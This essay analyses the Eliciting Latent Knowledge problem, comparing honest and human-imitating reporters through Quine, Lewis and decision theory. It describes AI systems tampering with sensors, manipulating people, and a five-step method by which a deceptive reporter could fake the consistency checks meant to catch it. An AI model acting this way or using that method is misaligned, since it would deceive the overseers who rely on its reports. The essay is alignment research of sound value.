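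Adding more cases helps us choose between two translations only if the translations differ on some of them. In the vault's easy cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give exactly the same answers, so a million more easy cases would not rule out either one.

David Lewis went furthest in the other direction. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how those facts fix what Karl believes, wants and means. He listed constraints on any answer. For example, Karl should have roughly the beliefs his experience makes reasonable, and his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires. Lewis's creed was that if anyone proved that two different solutions fit all the known constraints perfectly, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

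He conceded that solutions might differ in the technical apparatus of the grammar they assign to Karl's language, which he did not mind. He also conceded that perhaps no solution fits perfectly and several imperfect ones do about equally well. This second concession matters more for neural networks. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which a network's internal workings don't correspond to human concepts at any level of detail, or even to anything a person would recognise as a concept. Such a network may have no perfect translation.

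Lewis's creed is a reasonable attitude for a researcher to take towards the two reporters, although it is not an argument and no example could refute it. The human simulator fits all the training data, but we know it is the wrong reporter, so the training must have left out a constraint.

### The human simulator in conversation

Quine's practical standards do not easily supply a constraint that selects the direct translator, because fluent conversation favours the human simulator when the two reporters disagree. The human simulator answers as a viewer would, so the conversation runs smoothly and its answers don't surprise the owner. Every belief it attributes to the predictor is one that a sensible viewer might hold. The direct translator does just as well until a perfect theft, when it reports that the pedestal is empty although the screen shows a diamond. An owner who thinks that startling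 falsehoods are usually mistranslations will blame the reporter, and may well retrain it until it stops making such reports.

A defender of Quine could answer that the owner has misapplied the principle of charity. The owner should consider what it would be reasonable to believe in the predictor's position. The predictor has worked out what the thief does to the camera, and anyone who knew that would believe that the diamond was gone. This is correct, but the owner would already need a translation to tell what the predictor has worked out. Quine's linguist gets around this difficulty through empathy, by imagining himself in the speaker's situation. Quine justified this by presuming that the speakers' minds are much like ours unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a predictor represents the world as a list of what is at every point in space, that is evidence to the contrary.

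The defender could also cite Quine's remark that predictable utterances convey no news. The human simulator outputs only what the owner would have concluded anyway, so its conversation is fluent but pointless. This explains well what is wrong with the simulator, but surprise is no better a test than fluency, because a broken reporter would also surprise the owner.

Simplicity seems a more promising standard, but it could favour the human simulator if the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for being complicated. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world, whereas the direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. However, the human simulator's size depends on the human's model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the direct translator may have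 to become more complicated. For example, if a predictor represents the world as physical fields, a direct translator that counts the people in a room may have to work up from fields to atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies.

Quine's reassurance that what surfaces at no checkpoint can do no harm is also easy to misapply here, because he meant every checkpoint that people could possibly share. An empty pedestal would surface at one of those. The owner's actual checkpoints are recordings, and a theft can do a great deal of harm without showing up on a recording.

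### Coherence across many cases

Quine's third test of communication, the coherence of what people say, is more helpful. Comparing a liar's stories may expose him even if each one sounds plausible. The human simulator works out its answer to each case separately, so Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistencies across many cases. Suppose two cases involve almost the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious to a viewer in only one. A reporter that describes tampering only in that case is probably reporting what a viewer would notice.

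They also describe a subtler sign, which they call "strange correlations". A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across all cases, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of the vault's action sequences have an innocent-looking property, X. For example, the vault's computer may repeatedly access one location in its memory, which can corrupt nearby memory as a first step toward corrupting the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49% chance of tampering when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't know that it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%. The predictor therefore assigns about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe when X is present, while the person puts that chance at only 2%.

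The direct translator reports the predictor's estimates of a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault successfully defends the diamond. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 49% of 1%, or about 0.5%.

The human simulator reasons about the predicted footage as a person would. In the 50% of cases where the diamond looks safe, the person has two possible explanations, tampering and a successful defence. The person thought each had a 1% chance beforehand, so now gives each about a 50% chance. Over all the cases with X, the human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It hardly ever reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

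| When X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, as reported | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the human simulator's chance of both, but the method they use for its other figures gives half that. The person's original chance of both was 0.01% (1% of 1%), which is 0.5% of the 2% of cases in which the person expected the diamond to look safe. The diamond actually looks safe in only half of the cases with X, which reduces the 0.5% to 0.25%. The correction makes little difference to the argument, since either figure is far below 6%.

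So in the human simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence almost never occur together, although nothing in the vault prevents it. The pattern comes from how a person explains footage. Trainers would not need to know what happened on any particular night to penalise reporters for producing it. This standard improves on fluency, which depends on how each answer sounds to someone who may have been fooled.

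The check has to compare the strength of the correlation, not just look for one. A real vault might have the resources to stop the robber or to tamper with the sensors, but not both, and then the direct translator would also report that they tend to exclude each other. Christiano and colleagues maintain that the human simulator's correlation will still be more strongly negative whenever the predictor gives the diamond a higher chance of looking safe than the person does. If the person overestimates that chance, the human simulator's error can make the correlation positive. The trainers can find out which applies by running the reporter on many cases with X, but they need to be able to recognise X, which might take a lot of work.

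### How a bad reporter could fake the correlations

A reporter trained under such a penalty need not become honest. Christiano and colleagues describe how one could keep imitating a person and hide the evidence:

1. It starts with the human simulator's answers.
2. It looks for a property X of the present case that would make the human simulator report a suspicious correlation between two other things, such as tampering and the diamond's being safe.
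3. It works out whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of the resulting footage, and hence which way the suspicious correlation would go.
4. It shifts its answers in the opposite direction, while keeping its predictions about the footage the same.
5. It repeats this for enough properties to save more in penalties than the adjustments cost.

The result might look even more consistent than honest translation. The penalty depends on the direction of a human simulator's correlations, and the faker can push its own correlations the other way, while the direct translator can only report the correlations that the predictor finds. Christiano and colleagues would like a penalty that is always lowest for the direct translator, but they think this will be difficult because the human's picture of the world contains systematic errors. They don't know whether this problem rules out the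 approach.

The best hope is that faking would take too much computation. If the trainers choose cases at random, the reporter cannot predict which of its other answers they will compare with the current one, so its false answers would have to be consistent across a huge number of possible comparisons. Christiano and colleagues point to a result in the theory of computation about an examiner with limited computing power who questions powerful witnesses. The examiner can confirm a much wider range of claims with two witnesses who cannot communicate than with one, because neither knows what the other has been asked, which makes a false story extremely hard to keep consistent. Past some point, honest translation might take less computation than any other way of giving consistent answers.

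Most of the computation needed for faking depends only on the human's model, which may be tiny compared with the predictor. The third step, finding where people's expectations are wrong, seems to require running the predictor on many cases, but the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the predictor is a trillion times as large as the human's model, a model only twice as large as the human's might still reveal many of the human's mistakes, using almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument very far from conclusive, and they think there may well be a consistency check under which honesty takes much less computation than faking.

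Even so, they suspect that there is always some way to cheat. If there weren't, consistency alone would establish the truth, but in practice people seem to need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories. Quine thought much the same about choosing between translation manuals that pass every test. His linguist can break a tie by choosing the simpler manual without losing anything, but in the vault example, the simpler of two consistent reporters could be the one that fails to report the theft.

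## Narrow elicitation: what it asks for and whether it is enough

No known test reliably picks out the direct translator, so it matters how much a reporter has to get right before its owner can rely on it. Christiano and colleagues require less than a perfect translation. They start with a model trained to do an ordinary task, such as forecasting footage. To solve ELK, a researcher has to change the model so that it can also answer a question in English. The new model must take about as much compute to train as the old one, run about as fast, and do the original task about as well when nobody asks it the question. When somebody does ask, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

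For a given situation and question, A′ ≻ A means that the model unambiguously knows that A′ is a better answer than A. The model fails if it answers A when A′ ≻ A for some A′, and any other answer is acceptable. Suppose the owner asks how many people are in the vault, and the predictor represents three people inside and a fourth standing in the doorway. Then 3 ≻ 9 and 4 ≻ 9, but neither 3 ≻ 4 nor 4 ≻ 3, so 3 and 4 are both acceptable. In mathematical terms, they are maximal elements. An ordering can have several maximal elements without having a maximum, a single answer that beats all the others.

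One reporter could therefore count people in doorways while another left them out, and both would succeed. The condition does not require a uniquely correct translation. It even allows indeterminacy about tampering, which would worry the owner most. If two translations disagreed about whether somebody had tampered with the camera, and no fact settled which was right, the model could not know that either answer was worse, so both would be acceptable. Although indeterminacy can't make the condition impossible to meet, it could make it worthless, because a reporter that always denied tampering would also pass. The condition protects the owner only if the model can sometimes know that "Nobody tampered with the camera" is wrong.

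Christiano and colleagues would build the same tolerance into training. A person compares the reporter's answer with an alternative, and the reporter's loss is 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter then incurs no loss for treating doorways differently from how the trainers do. This works badly for probabilities. Suppose the reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room, and it stays. An answer of 90% would have looked better, but 10% was not clearly wrong, because unlikely things happen. Their remedy is to have the predictor sample one definite course of events, in which the diamond either stays or goes, and to ask the reporter about that.

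### When the model knew better

Christiano and colleagues leave it to human judgement what a model "knows", which is one reason critics call the whole problem ill-posed. In place of a definition, they list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew better. Suppose a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will go on showing a diamond. The owner asks what the camera is looking at. The reporter answers A, "the pedestal", when the better answer A′ is "a photograph". Let Z be what the camera is really looking at. The features are these:

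1. The question is plainly about something in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. Z has observable effects that people roughly understand. Everyone knows that a camera pointed at a photograph films the photograph.
4. The model understands how people use the words in the question. It would also answer correctly in cases where people could work out Z for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
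5. Z matters to the model's original task, because a different Z would have called for a very different forecast.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with Z, and the model forecasts better because it does.
7. In this particular case, the forecast scores much better than it would have if A had been the better answer, and the feature that goes along with Z explains why.

Many rival translations are harmless because A and A′ are required to be very different. When the answers are numbers, the gap between them has to be large compared with both the uncertainty about the quantity and the vagueness of its definition. If two reporters put the stolen diamond 2.0 and 2.1 kilometres away because they measure from different doors, neither is wrong, but a reporter that puts it on the pedestal is wrong. Christiano and colleagues treat robbery in the same way. Their central example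 of an undetectable robbery is a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it. They would not reject a training method because its reporter was uncertain about a less central case, such as a thief replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

The last item on the list depends heavily on how we imagine A being true. If the thief had left the lens alone, the footage would have shown the theft, and the forecast of a quiet room would have scored badly. So the predictor's success depended on his covering the lens. It did not depend on where the diamond ended up, because the footage would have been the same if he had covered the lens and gone home without the diamond. Unless the photograph is likely to fall down later, the predictor has little reason to work out where the diamond is. A reporter that wrongly says the diamond is on its pedestal might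 then be giving an answer that the predictor does not know to be false.

So the owner would do better to ask whether the video shows what is happening in the room. Christiano and colleagues observe that a "no" is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understands how the tampering works.

### Asking why things look normal

The vault stands in for a larger case, in which powerful AI systems run much of the world and the people on camera appear safe and contented. The obvious explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living ordinary lives, and working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that can tell this history apart from every other history that would produce the same footage. In those other histories, the data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be filming a moving picture, automata built to look like people, or actors trained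 to look happy. The original people might even still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

In each of the other histories, things look normal only because someone did extra work to make them look that way. A moving picture could show almost anything, and someone had to take care to make it show people going about their business. The owner can therefore ask the same question about any kind of fake, including kinds nobody has thought of: does this look normal for the normal reason? The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops this idea into a search for unusual causes inside the network. The reporter does not have to explain the fake. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied if it attributed the footage to chance, or to something beyond human understanding, as long as it did not say that people were simply living their lives.

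Tampering that nobody could ever detect still matters if it fakes the people themselves. A recording of people calmly deciding what to do is no substitute for people really doing so, however convincing it is, and only the causal history distinguishes the two. A doctored recording of an empty car park does much less harm, provided people are alive, in their right minds and free to think.

Extra sensors might catch some of these fakes without any reporter, because an AI that has fooled one camera may not have prepared for another installed later. The Alignment Research Center accepts in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that hopes like this may hold in practice, but gives counterexamples to the proposals that rely on them.

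### Chairs, miasma, strawberries and neurons

Four borderline cases help to show which questions a narrow reporter has to get right.

An AI might describe the world as fundamental fields that never stop changing, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects that last. Even if nothing in the AI's picture of the world persists from one minute to the next, it should say yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, because people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05. But if someone has secretly swapped the chair for a look-alike, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

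Now suppose that someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. This is a fast version of the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced until none of the originals remain. Whether it is still the same chair is ambiguous, and Christiano and colleagues accept either answer from the reporter. But the chair looks the same because somebody chose matching pieces, so the reporter must not say that it has just been sitting there.

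In the next case, the overseers wrongly believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows that it comes from viruses. If ten people fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should tell the overseers that miasma was present, since that is their word for whatever makes people at the same party fall ill together. If a terrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not blame miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. The right answer is less clear-cut here than in the case of the chair. The overseers' idea of miasma is not detailed enough to settle whether a room with one sneezing guest contains it, and Christiano and colleagues would not accept any case about miasma as proof that a reporter had failed. Even the approved answer is of limited use, because someone who hears that miasma was present may open a window, which helps, but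 may also move away from the marsh for no benefit.

Suppose next that people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. The arrangement of the object's atoms doesn't obviously settle whether it is "really" a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking where it came from instead. If somebody picked it from a plant, we can ask where that plant came from, and so on, until we reach a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual and was unambiguously a strawberry plant. An object that the AI assembled from atoms has no such ancestry, whatever we decide to call it.

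In their version, the normal plant grew from a seed of an earlier strawberry plant. But commercial growers mostly raise new plants from runners, the shoots that a parent plant sends out along the ground, so a reporter that took the story literally would raise the alarm over nearly every strawberry in the shops. People's picture of the normal cause can be wrong even in normal cases. The reporter therefore has to read "grew from a seed" generously, as it reads "miasma", and how generously is a matter of judgement.

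The last case is Bob, a man whose neurons contain tiny machines. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and a machine nudges a neuron so that he says 7. People have no explanation for such choices beyond randomness, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the answer to why he said it. They treat people's ignorance of the machines like their ignorance of the chemistry of neurons. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". People would explain this by saying that he learned it and remembers it. If somebody has replaced the part of his brain that does the remembering with a machine that works out the answer, it is unambiguously wrong to say that he answered because he learned it in school.

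In all four cases, it remains unclear how to classify the thing, but it is much clearer whether the usual process produced it. Even so, a reporter can answer every clear question about Bob correctly without ever mentioning the machine that made him say 7. Someone who controlled that machine could influence any of Bob's actions for which he could not name a reason.

### The argument that narrow answers are enough

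Christiano and colleagues think there is "a good chance" that narrow answers are all that people need in order to deploy powerful AI safely. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI does not have to know what the best future would be. It only has to keep people safe and give them room to become wiser.
2. In a future that is going well, it is obvious whether people are alive, healthy and happy.
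3. If that ever stops being obvious, something has already gone wrong, so ambiguity is itself a reason to reject a plan.
4. People can leave the harder questions, including what they want in the long run, to their later selves.

If all this is true, the owner never needs the right answer to an ambiguous question. Christiano and colleagues don't rest their research on this argument, because they think it makes sense to start with the narrow problem anyway. But the pragmatic reply to ELK, that imperfect answers are good enough for safety, depends on something like it.

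The idea that an AI only has to keep people safe for now depends on this taking a fairly small share of its resources. Christiano and colleagues expect some AI systems to compete for resources and influence, perhaps against systems that have no concern for people. An AI acting for humanity would have to compete too, so that future people inherit enough influence to carry out whatever they decide. It could copy its rivals' methods, but it would also have to keep billions of people fed, housed and free to think. It could probably keep up if that took a hundredth of its resources, but if it took half, people might have to choose between safety and influence. Christiano and colleagues list the small share as an assumption and do not argue for it in detail.

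Waiting can also settle questions that people meant to leave open. For example, we may not yet have the concepts to judge whether some alien form of life matters morally. In the meantime, an AI that follows present moral views might destroy that life while building a power station. A narrow reporter would not warn anyone, because it only answers questions that people already know how to ask.

### Searching among strange futures

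The claim that good futures aren't ambiguous is plausible for futures that people would reach on their own. But the vault's AI considers a vast number of plans and keeps the one that scores best, so it may find situations that would almost never arise by accident.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this kind of danger with prime numbers. To test whether *n* is prime, the Fermat test picks a number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Carmichael numbers are not prime, but they also pass for every *a* that shares no factor with them. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only 7 Carmichael numbers, so a number in that range that keeps passing is almost certainly prime. Suppose, though, that we want a prime with some extra property P, and that all 7 Carmichael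 numbers have P but only one prime in a thousand does. We should then expect only about 1.2 primes with P, so about 85% of the numbers that keep passing and have P would be Carmichael numbers.

ARC uses the example to explain how a search could turn up sensor tampering that is very rare among ordinary plans. The example applies equally well to ambiguous futures. Suppose an AI could free up a great deal of energy by moving people into a state where it is unclear whether they are still alive, such as a computer simulation. Plans that lead to such states are very rare in general, but they may be common among plans that free up that much energy.

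The success condition doesn't prevent this, because both "They are alive" and "They are not alive" would be acceptable answers. A reporter could say "They are alive" every time and still succeed. The search would then favor those plans, and the ambiguity could serve as a warning only if someone found out about it.

The owner could also ask whether it is clear that they are alive. In the middle of the grey area, "Yes, it's clear" is unambiguously wrong, so a successful reporter would not give that answer. In some cases it will still be unclear whether the matter is clear, but these lie closer to the futures in which people are plainly alive, so a search that exploits them does less damage. Questions about causal history help even more. It may be impossible to say whether a simulated person is alive, but it is certainly false that she appears on the screen because she got up this morning and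 went to work as usual.

Both remedies depend on the owner asking the right questions about every plan that scores well and treating anything other than a clear "yes" as a "no". With that policy, Christiano and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about strange futures. But their success condition does not include the policy, which concerns how the reporter is used.

### Welcome changes that look like tampering

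Refusing whatever has an unusual cause would also rule out a lot of good things. Suppose Bob has had a stroke, and the tiny machines in his brain are a treatment designed by an AI. They bridge the damaged tissue and let him remember things again. When he says "Paris", it is partly because he learned it in school and partly because of the machines. Nothing has gone wrong, and the treatment has made him better, but it also means that the reporter can't call this the normal process and that it may be ambiguous whether he is remembering at all.

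Christiano and colleagues have a partial reply. Narrow answers distinguish a future in which everyone is dead but happy people appear on camera from one in which people are safe for reasons nobody understands. The owner can therefore ask separately whether Bob is alive and well and whether anything unusual has happened to him. This works for most medical treatments, since a woman with an artificial heart is plainly alive, however strange the reason for her pulse. It doesn't help with changes that make the meaning of "alive" unclear, such as moving into a simulation, even if the people had thought about it for years and wanted to go.

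What counts as a normal cause also depends on what people understand, which can change. Once doctors have studied the brain implant and Bob has agreed to it, they would include it in their own explanation of his memory, and a report that mentions it would not alarm anyone. False alarms would then mostly concern inventions that people have not yet had time to learn about. Christiano and colleagues could accept some delay, because they would be content for AI systems to do mostly basic things while people work out what they want.

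But false alarms can do harm too. If the invention were a cure for cancer, people would die because of the delay, and people who hear an alarm every day eventually switch it off. How often false alarms would occur depends on how fast AI systems change ordinary life, and we can't determine that from the definition of narrow elicitation.

### Handing decisions to later selves

If the owner wants to use narrow answers to judge a plan whose effects last for centuries, she needs a way to judge things she doesn't yet understand. Christiano and colleagues propose that she delegate to future versions of herself. Let H₀ be the owner today. Her AI is considering many plans, each of which would produce a slightly different version of her tomorrow. In one, the AI locks the door tonight, and in another it doesn't. She asks the reporter what happens to each version over the next 24 hours. If one of them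 has missed a meal, she will probably prefer the other. Her favourite becomes H₁, who chooses H₂ in the same way, and so on for a long time. If *uₜ*(*h*) is how willing Hₜ is to delegate to a possible next version *h*, then Hₜ₊₁ is the *h* with the largest *uₜ*(*h*). The AI finally picks the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Of these delegates, only H₀ exists when the AI makes its choice, so the AI has to predict what the others would say, even though they may live centuries from now. Christiano and colleagues answer that it needs to predict very little. Whatever those people value, they will be unhappy if they have no power to act on it, so the AI can aim to keep people safe and to hold on to influence on their behalf. An AI that wanted power for itself would already have to reason about how its future copies would use that power, so reasoning about the delegates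 should add only modest work.

Errors could build up over so many steps. If each daily handover had a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of ten years without a bad one would be about 2.6% (0.999³⁶⁵⁰). Christiano and colleagues accept the risk because people already face it in ordinary life. People decide every day what sort of person to be tomorrow, and if they become wise, they do so through a long series of such decisions. They can also go slowly and change little at a time, just as they could without AI.

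The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the search. In ordinary life, nobody searches through a million versions of tomorrow's owner for the one that today's owner will like best. If her judgement is slightly unreliable, she has probably overrated her favourite out of a million. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge something close to this in a footnote, where they say that she may prefer to delegate to a range of possible people because any single person she picks might be unusually likely to choose badly.

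Gradual change is a problem too, even if she makes no mistakes from day to day. The thief who replaces the diamond one atom at a time never does enough in a single day for the owner to say she has lost it. Similarly, each delegate could be an acceptable successor to the one before, yet the last could be someone H₀ would never have chosen. This change might be growth, since most adults hold views that would have surprised them as children, but it might also be corruption, and asking about one day at a time will not reveal which.

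Delegation also requires the AI to answer hypothetical questions as well as predict what will happen. The owner has to ask things like what she would say next week if the AI did one thing now and another on Tuesday. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether this is reasonable to ask, but they think it may be, because any AI that makes long-term plans has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

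### Manipulation that narrow questions miss

The scheme depends on later selves who have reached their views in a healthy way. Christiano and colleagues concede that a narrow reporter cannot check this. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible in the world designs a ten-second advertisement. Somebody watches it and, five years later, decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her life to making them. If she looked back over those five years, she would find nothing amiss, because she cannot distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand from noise. The reporter would not help, because it can attribute to chance anything that people cannot explain, including her change of heart.

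The proposal relies on successful manipulation being rare unless somebody is aiming for it, so the reporter doesn't have to detect it. Suppose a person could watch any of a thousand advertisements, has no strong preference among them beforehand, and only one would turn her into a paperclip maker. If the AI predicts what she would think after watching each one, then in 999 of those predictions she considers a world full of paperclips a bad outcome. She can go with the majority without knowing how the manipulative advertisement works or even that anybody designed it.

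For this to work, her AI has to consider what other people might have done as well as what it might do itself, and say what she would have thought if the marketer had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues say it is fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK. If the marketer's AI is much more capable than hers, her AI may not be able to work out which advertisements he considered. They hope it could still reason in general terms about what he was trying to achieve.

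Her own AI might also manipulate her, since making her easy to please could be much simpler than making money for her in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have each possible future graded only by someone outside it, who would use the AI's predictions and the reporter's answers. The AI would then gain nothing by making the people in that future easier to satisfy. They admit that this brings complications, since the grader may want different things from the people whose lives she is judging.

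Going by the majority can also give the wrong answer even without manipulation. Suppose that people stay sane only if they breathe air of roughly the present composition, and that any other mixture slowly drives them mad in ways an observer would not notice. If the AI considers a thousand atmospheres, most of the owner's possible later selves are mad, and the sane ones look like the exception. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues would use the average view unless there is a reason to trust a particular situation more, for example because it is the closest to the conditions in which people have always lived.

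That deals with the atmosphere but not with good arguments. Suppose someone happens upon an unfamiliar book and comes to see that a practice she had always accepted is cruel. In most of her possible futures she never opens the book, so those later selves would outvote the one who learned from it. Past conditions don't help either, because the book is valuable for being unlike anything in her past. To treat the book differently from the advertisement, the AI would have to know which of them had persuaded her with good reasons, and narrow elicitation was supposed to let it avoid questions like that.

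## When different translations lead to the same decision

People who make the pragmatic reply rarely say exactly what makes an answer good enough for a decision. The definition here is reconstructed from standard decision theory, and Christiano and colleagues do not state it in this form. An admissible translator is a reporter that meets every constraint we are prepared to impose on a good translation. These constraints might include agreement with the training labels, consistency across cases and some of Quine's practical standards. Let **T** be the set of admissible translators (bold distinguishes it from the direct translator's function *T*). For any plan, each member of **T** takes the predictor's internal state and gives a probability *p* that the plan involves tampering. Translators are decision-equivalent in a given case if their probabilities all lead to the same act.

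### The costs of accepting and rejecting

Suppose the owner loses 100 if she accepts a plan that tampers with the sensors, and 5 if she rejects a sound plan, because she then has to hire guards for the night. She loses nothing in the other two cases. Her expected loss is then 100*p* if she accepts and 5(1 − *p*) if she rejects. Accepting is better when 100*p* < 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is below 5/105, or about 0.048.

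| Reports of tampering | Expected loss from accepting | Expected loss from rejecting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.95, 4.90, 4.85 | All accept |
| 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 60, 75, 90 | 2.00, 1.25, 0.50 | All reject |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.40 | 1, 3, 40 | 4.95, 4.85, 3.00 | Two accept, one rejects |

The translators who report 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 disagree by up to 30 percentage points, but the owner should do the same thing whichever one she believes. Two translators who reported 0.04 and 0.05 would recommend opposite acts, but the wrong choice would add only 0.8 at most to her expected loss. The disagreement is more troublesome in the last row of the table, where the worst expected loss is 40 for accepting the plan and 4.95 for rejecting it. An owner who can't tell which of those translators to believe has a good reason to reject the plan, even though two of the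 three favour it.

Whether a translation is good enough also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a tampered plan were less than 7.5, all three translators in the last row would lead to accepting the plan, and if it were more than 495, all three would lead to rejecting it. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the loss is between those two figures.

The calculation assumes that the translators mean the same thing by "tampering". In a borderline case, such as the AI turning the camera slightly, one translator might report a probability of 1 and another 0 because they define the word differently. The cost of 100 doesn't fit this case, because the owner chose it with a stolen diamond in mind and nobody has stolen anything. She would do better to assign costs to outcomes, such as losing the diamond, and ask each translator how likely those are.

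### Truth on every admissible reading

Some philosophers treat vague words in a similar way. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, but we could acceptably draw one at, for example, 180 or 183 centimetres. According to supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If a man is 181 centimetres tall, "He is tall" is neither true nor false. "He is tall or he isn't" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line.

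If the members of **T** are the acceptable readings, the owner can rely on whatever is true according to all of them. An "or" sentence can be true according to all of them even when neither half is. Suppose that according to one translator, a thief covered the lens, and according to another, he left the lens alone and swapped the diamond for a fake. The two accounts differ, but in both of them either the picture or the diamond is fake, which is enough to reject the plan. Decision-equivalence requires even less, since translators can lead to the same decision while giving different probabilities.

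### Partial identification

Economists often have to advise on a policy when the data only narrow its effects to a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, presents this as the economist's version of what philosophers call underdetermination. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. The remaining values form its identification region.

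Manski's simplest example involves missing data, and it also applies to the vault. Suppose people can tell what happened on 80% of nights, and tampering occurred on 1% of those. They know nothing about the other 20%. The overall rate of tampering could be as low as 0.8%, if none occurred on the unclear nights, or as high as 20.8%, if it occurred on all of them. Recording more nights will not narrow this range, which includes the owner's threshold of 4.8%. But if people could judge 97% of nights, the range would run from about 1% to about 4%. The owner still wouldn't know the rate, but she would know that accepting a typical plan was worth the risk.

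Researchers often fill such gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the ones they observed. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It would be reckless in the vault, because successful tampering is one reason a night can be hard to judge.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of methods for advising on policy, says that ambiguity about a policy's effect is a problem for the decision when the data allow both positive and negative effects, as in the table above. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide such decisions into two steps. The decision maker first discards every dominated act, meaning one that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. She then chooses among the remaining acts, and there is no uniquely best method for doing so.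 They quote a textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Decision-equivalence is one of those situations, and the owner hopes for it, because one of her two acts is then worse according to every translator.

The comparison with economics has a limit. In Manski's problems, one value in the identification region is true, but the data don't determine which. If translation is indeterminate, no member of **T** is uniquely right. The owner can follow a unanimous recommendation in either case, because it is what the one right translator recommends or, if several are equally right, because none of them gives her a reason to do anything else.

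### Choosing with a set of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that it is sometimes rational to have no single probability for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes his view that, on some evidence, a precise number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The encyclopedia's main entry, *Imprecise Probabilities*, describes how to represent such a state of belief as a set of probability functions and update each one when new evidence arrives. The reports from **T** form such a set.

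With a set of probabilities, the instruction to minimise expected loss may not pick out any act, and theorists have proposed several replacements. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six, of which three are relevant here:

- Levi's rule, called E-admissibility, permits an act if at least one probability in the set makes it the best one available.
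- Maximality permits an act unless some particular alternative is better according to every probability in the set. A forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, calls this a natural generalisation of maximising expected value.
- Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) selects the act whose worst expected result is least bad.

All three rules give the same decision when the translators are decision-equivalent. When the translators report tampering probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40, the first two rules permit both accepting and rejecting the plan, and only Γ-maximin requires the owner to reject it. So accepting that her probabilities form a set doesn't by itself commit the owner to caution. Levi's rule would let her accept the plan even though one translator reports a 40% chance of tampering.

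The rules diverge further if she has a third option. Suppose she can move the diamond to a bank for the night, at a loss of 4 whatever the plan would have done. The bank doesn't have the lowest expected loss under any of the three reports, so Levi's rule forbids it if the set contains only their probabilities. Maximality permits it, because accepting has a higher expected loss than the bank if *p* is 0.40, and rejecting does if *p* is 0.01. Γ-maximin requires it, because its worst expected loss is 4, compared with 4.95 for rejecting and 40 for accepting.

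Levi's rule would also permit the bank if the set contained the probabilities in between, since the bank is the cheapest option whenever *p* is between 0.04 and 0.20. It isn't obvious that the set should contain them, because a blend of two translations may not be a translation, even though a compromise between two opinions is a reasonable opinion. Quine similarly told linguists not to switch between translation manuals from sentence to sentence.

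### Worst cases, regrets and averages

Γ-maximin gives sensible advice in these examples, but rules based only on the worst case can be extreme. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in a large class of policy problems, ignoring all the data is optimal by the worst-case standard. An owner in a comparable position would reject every plan, regardless of what the reporters output.

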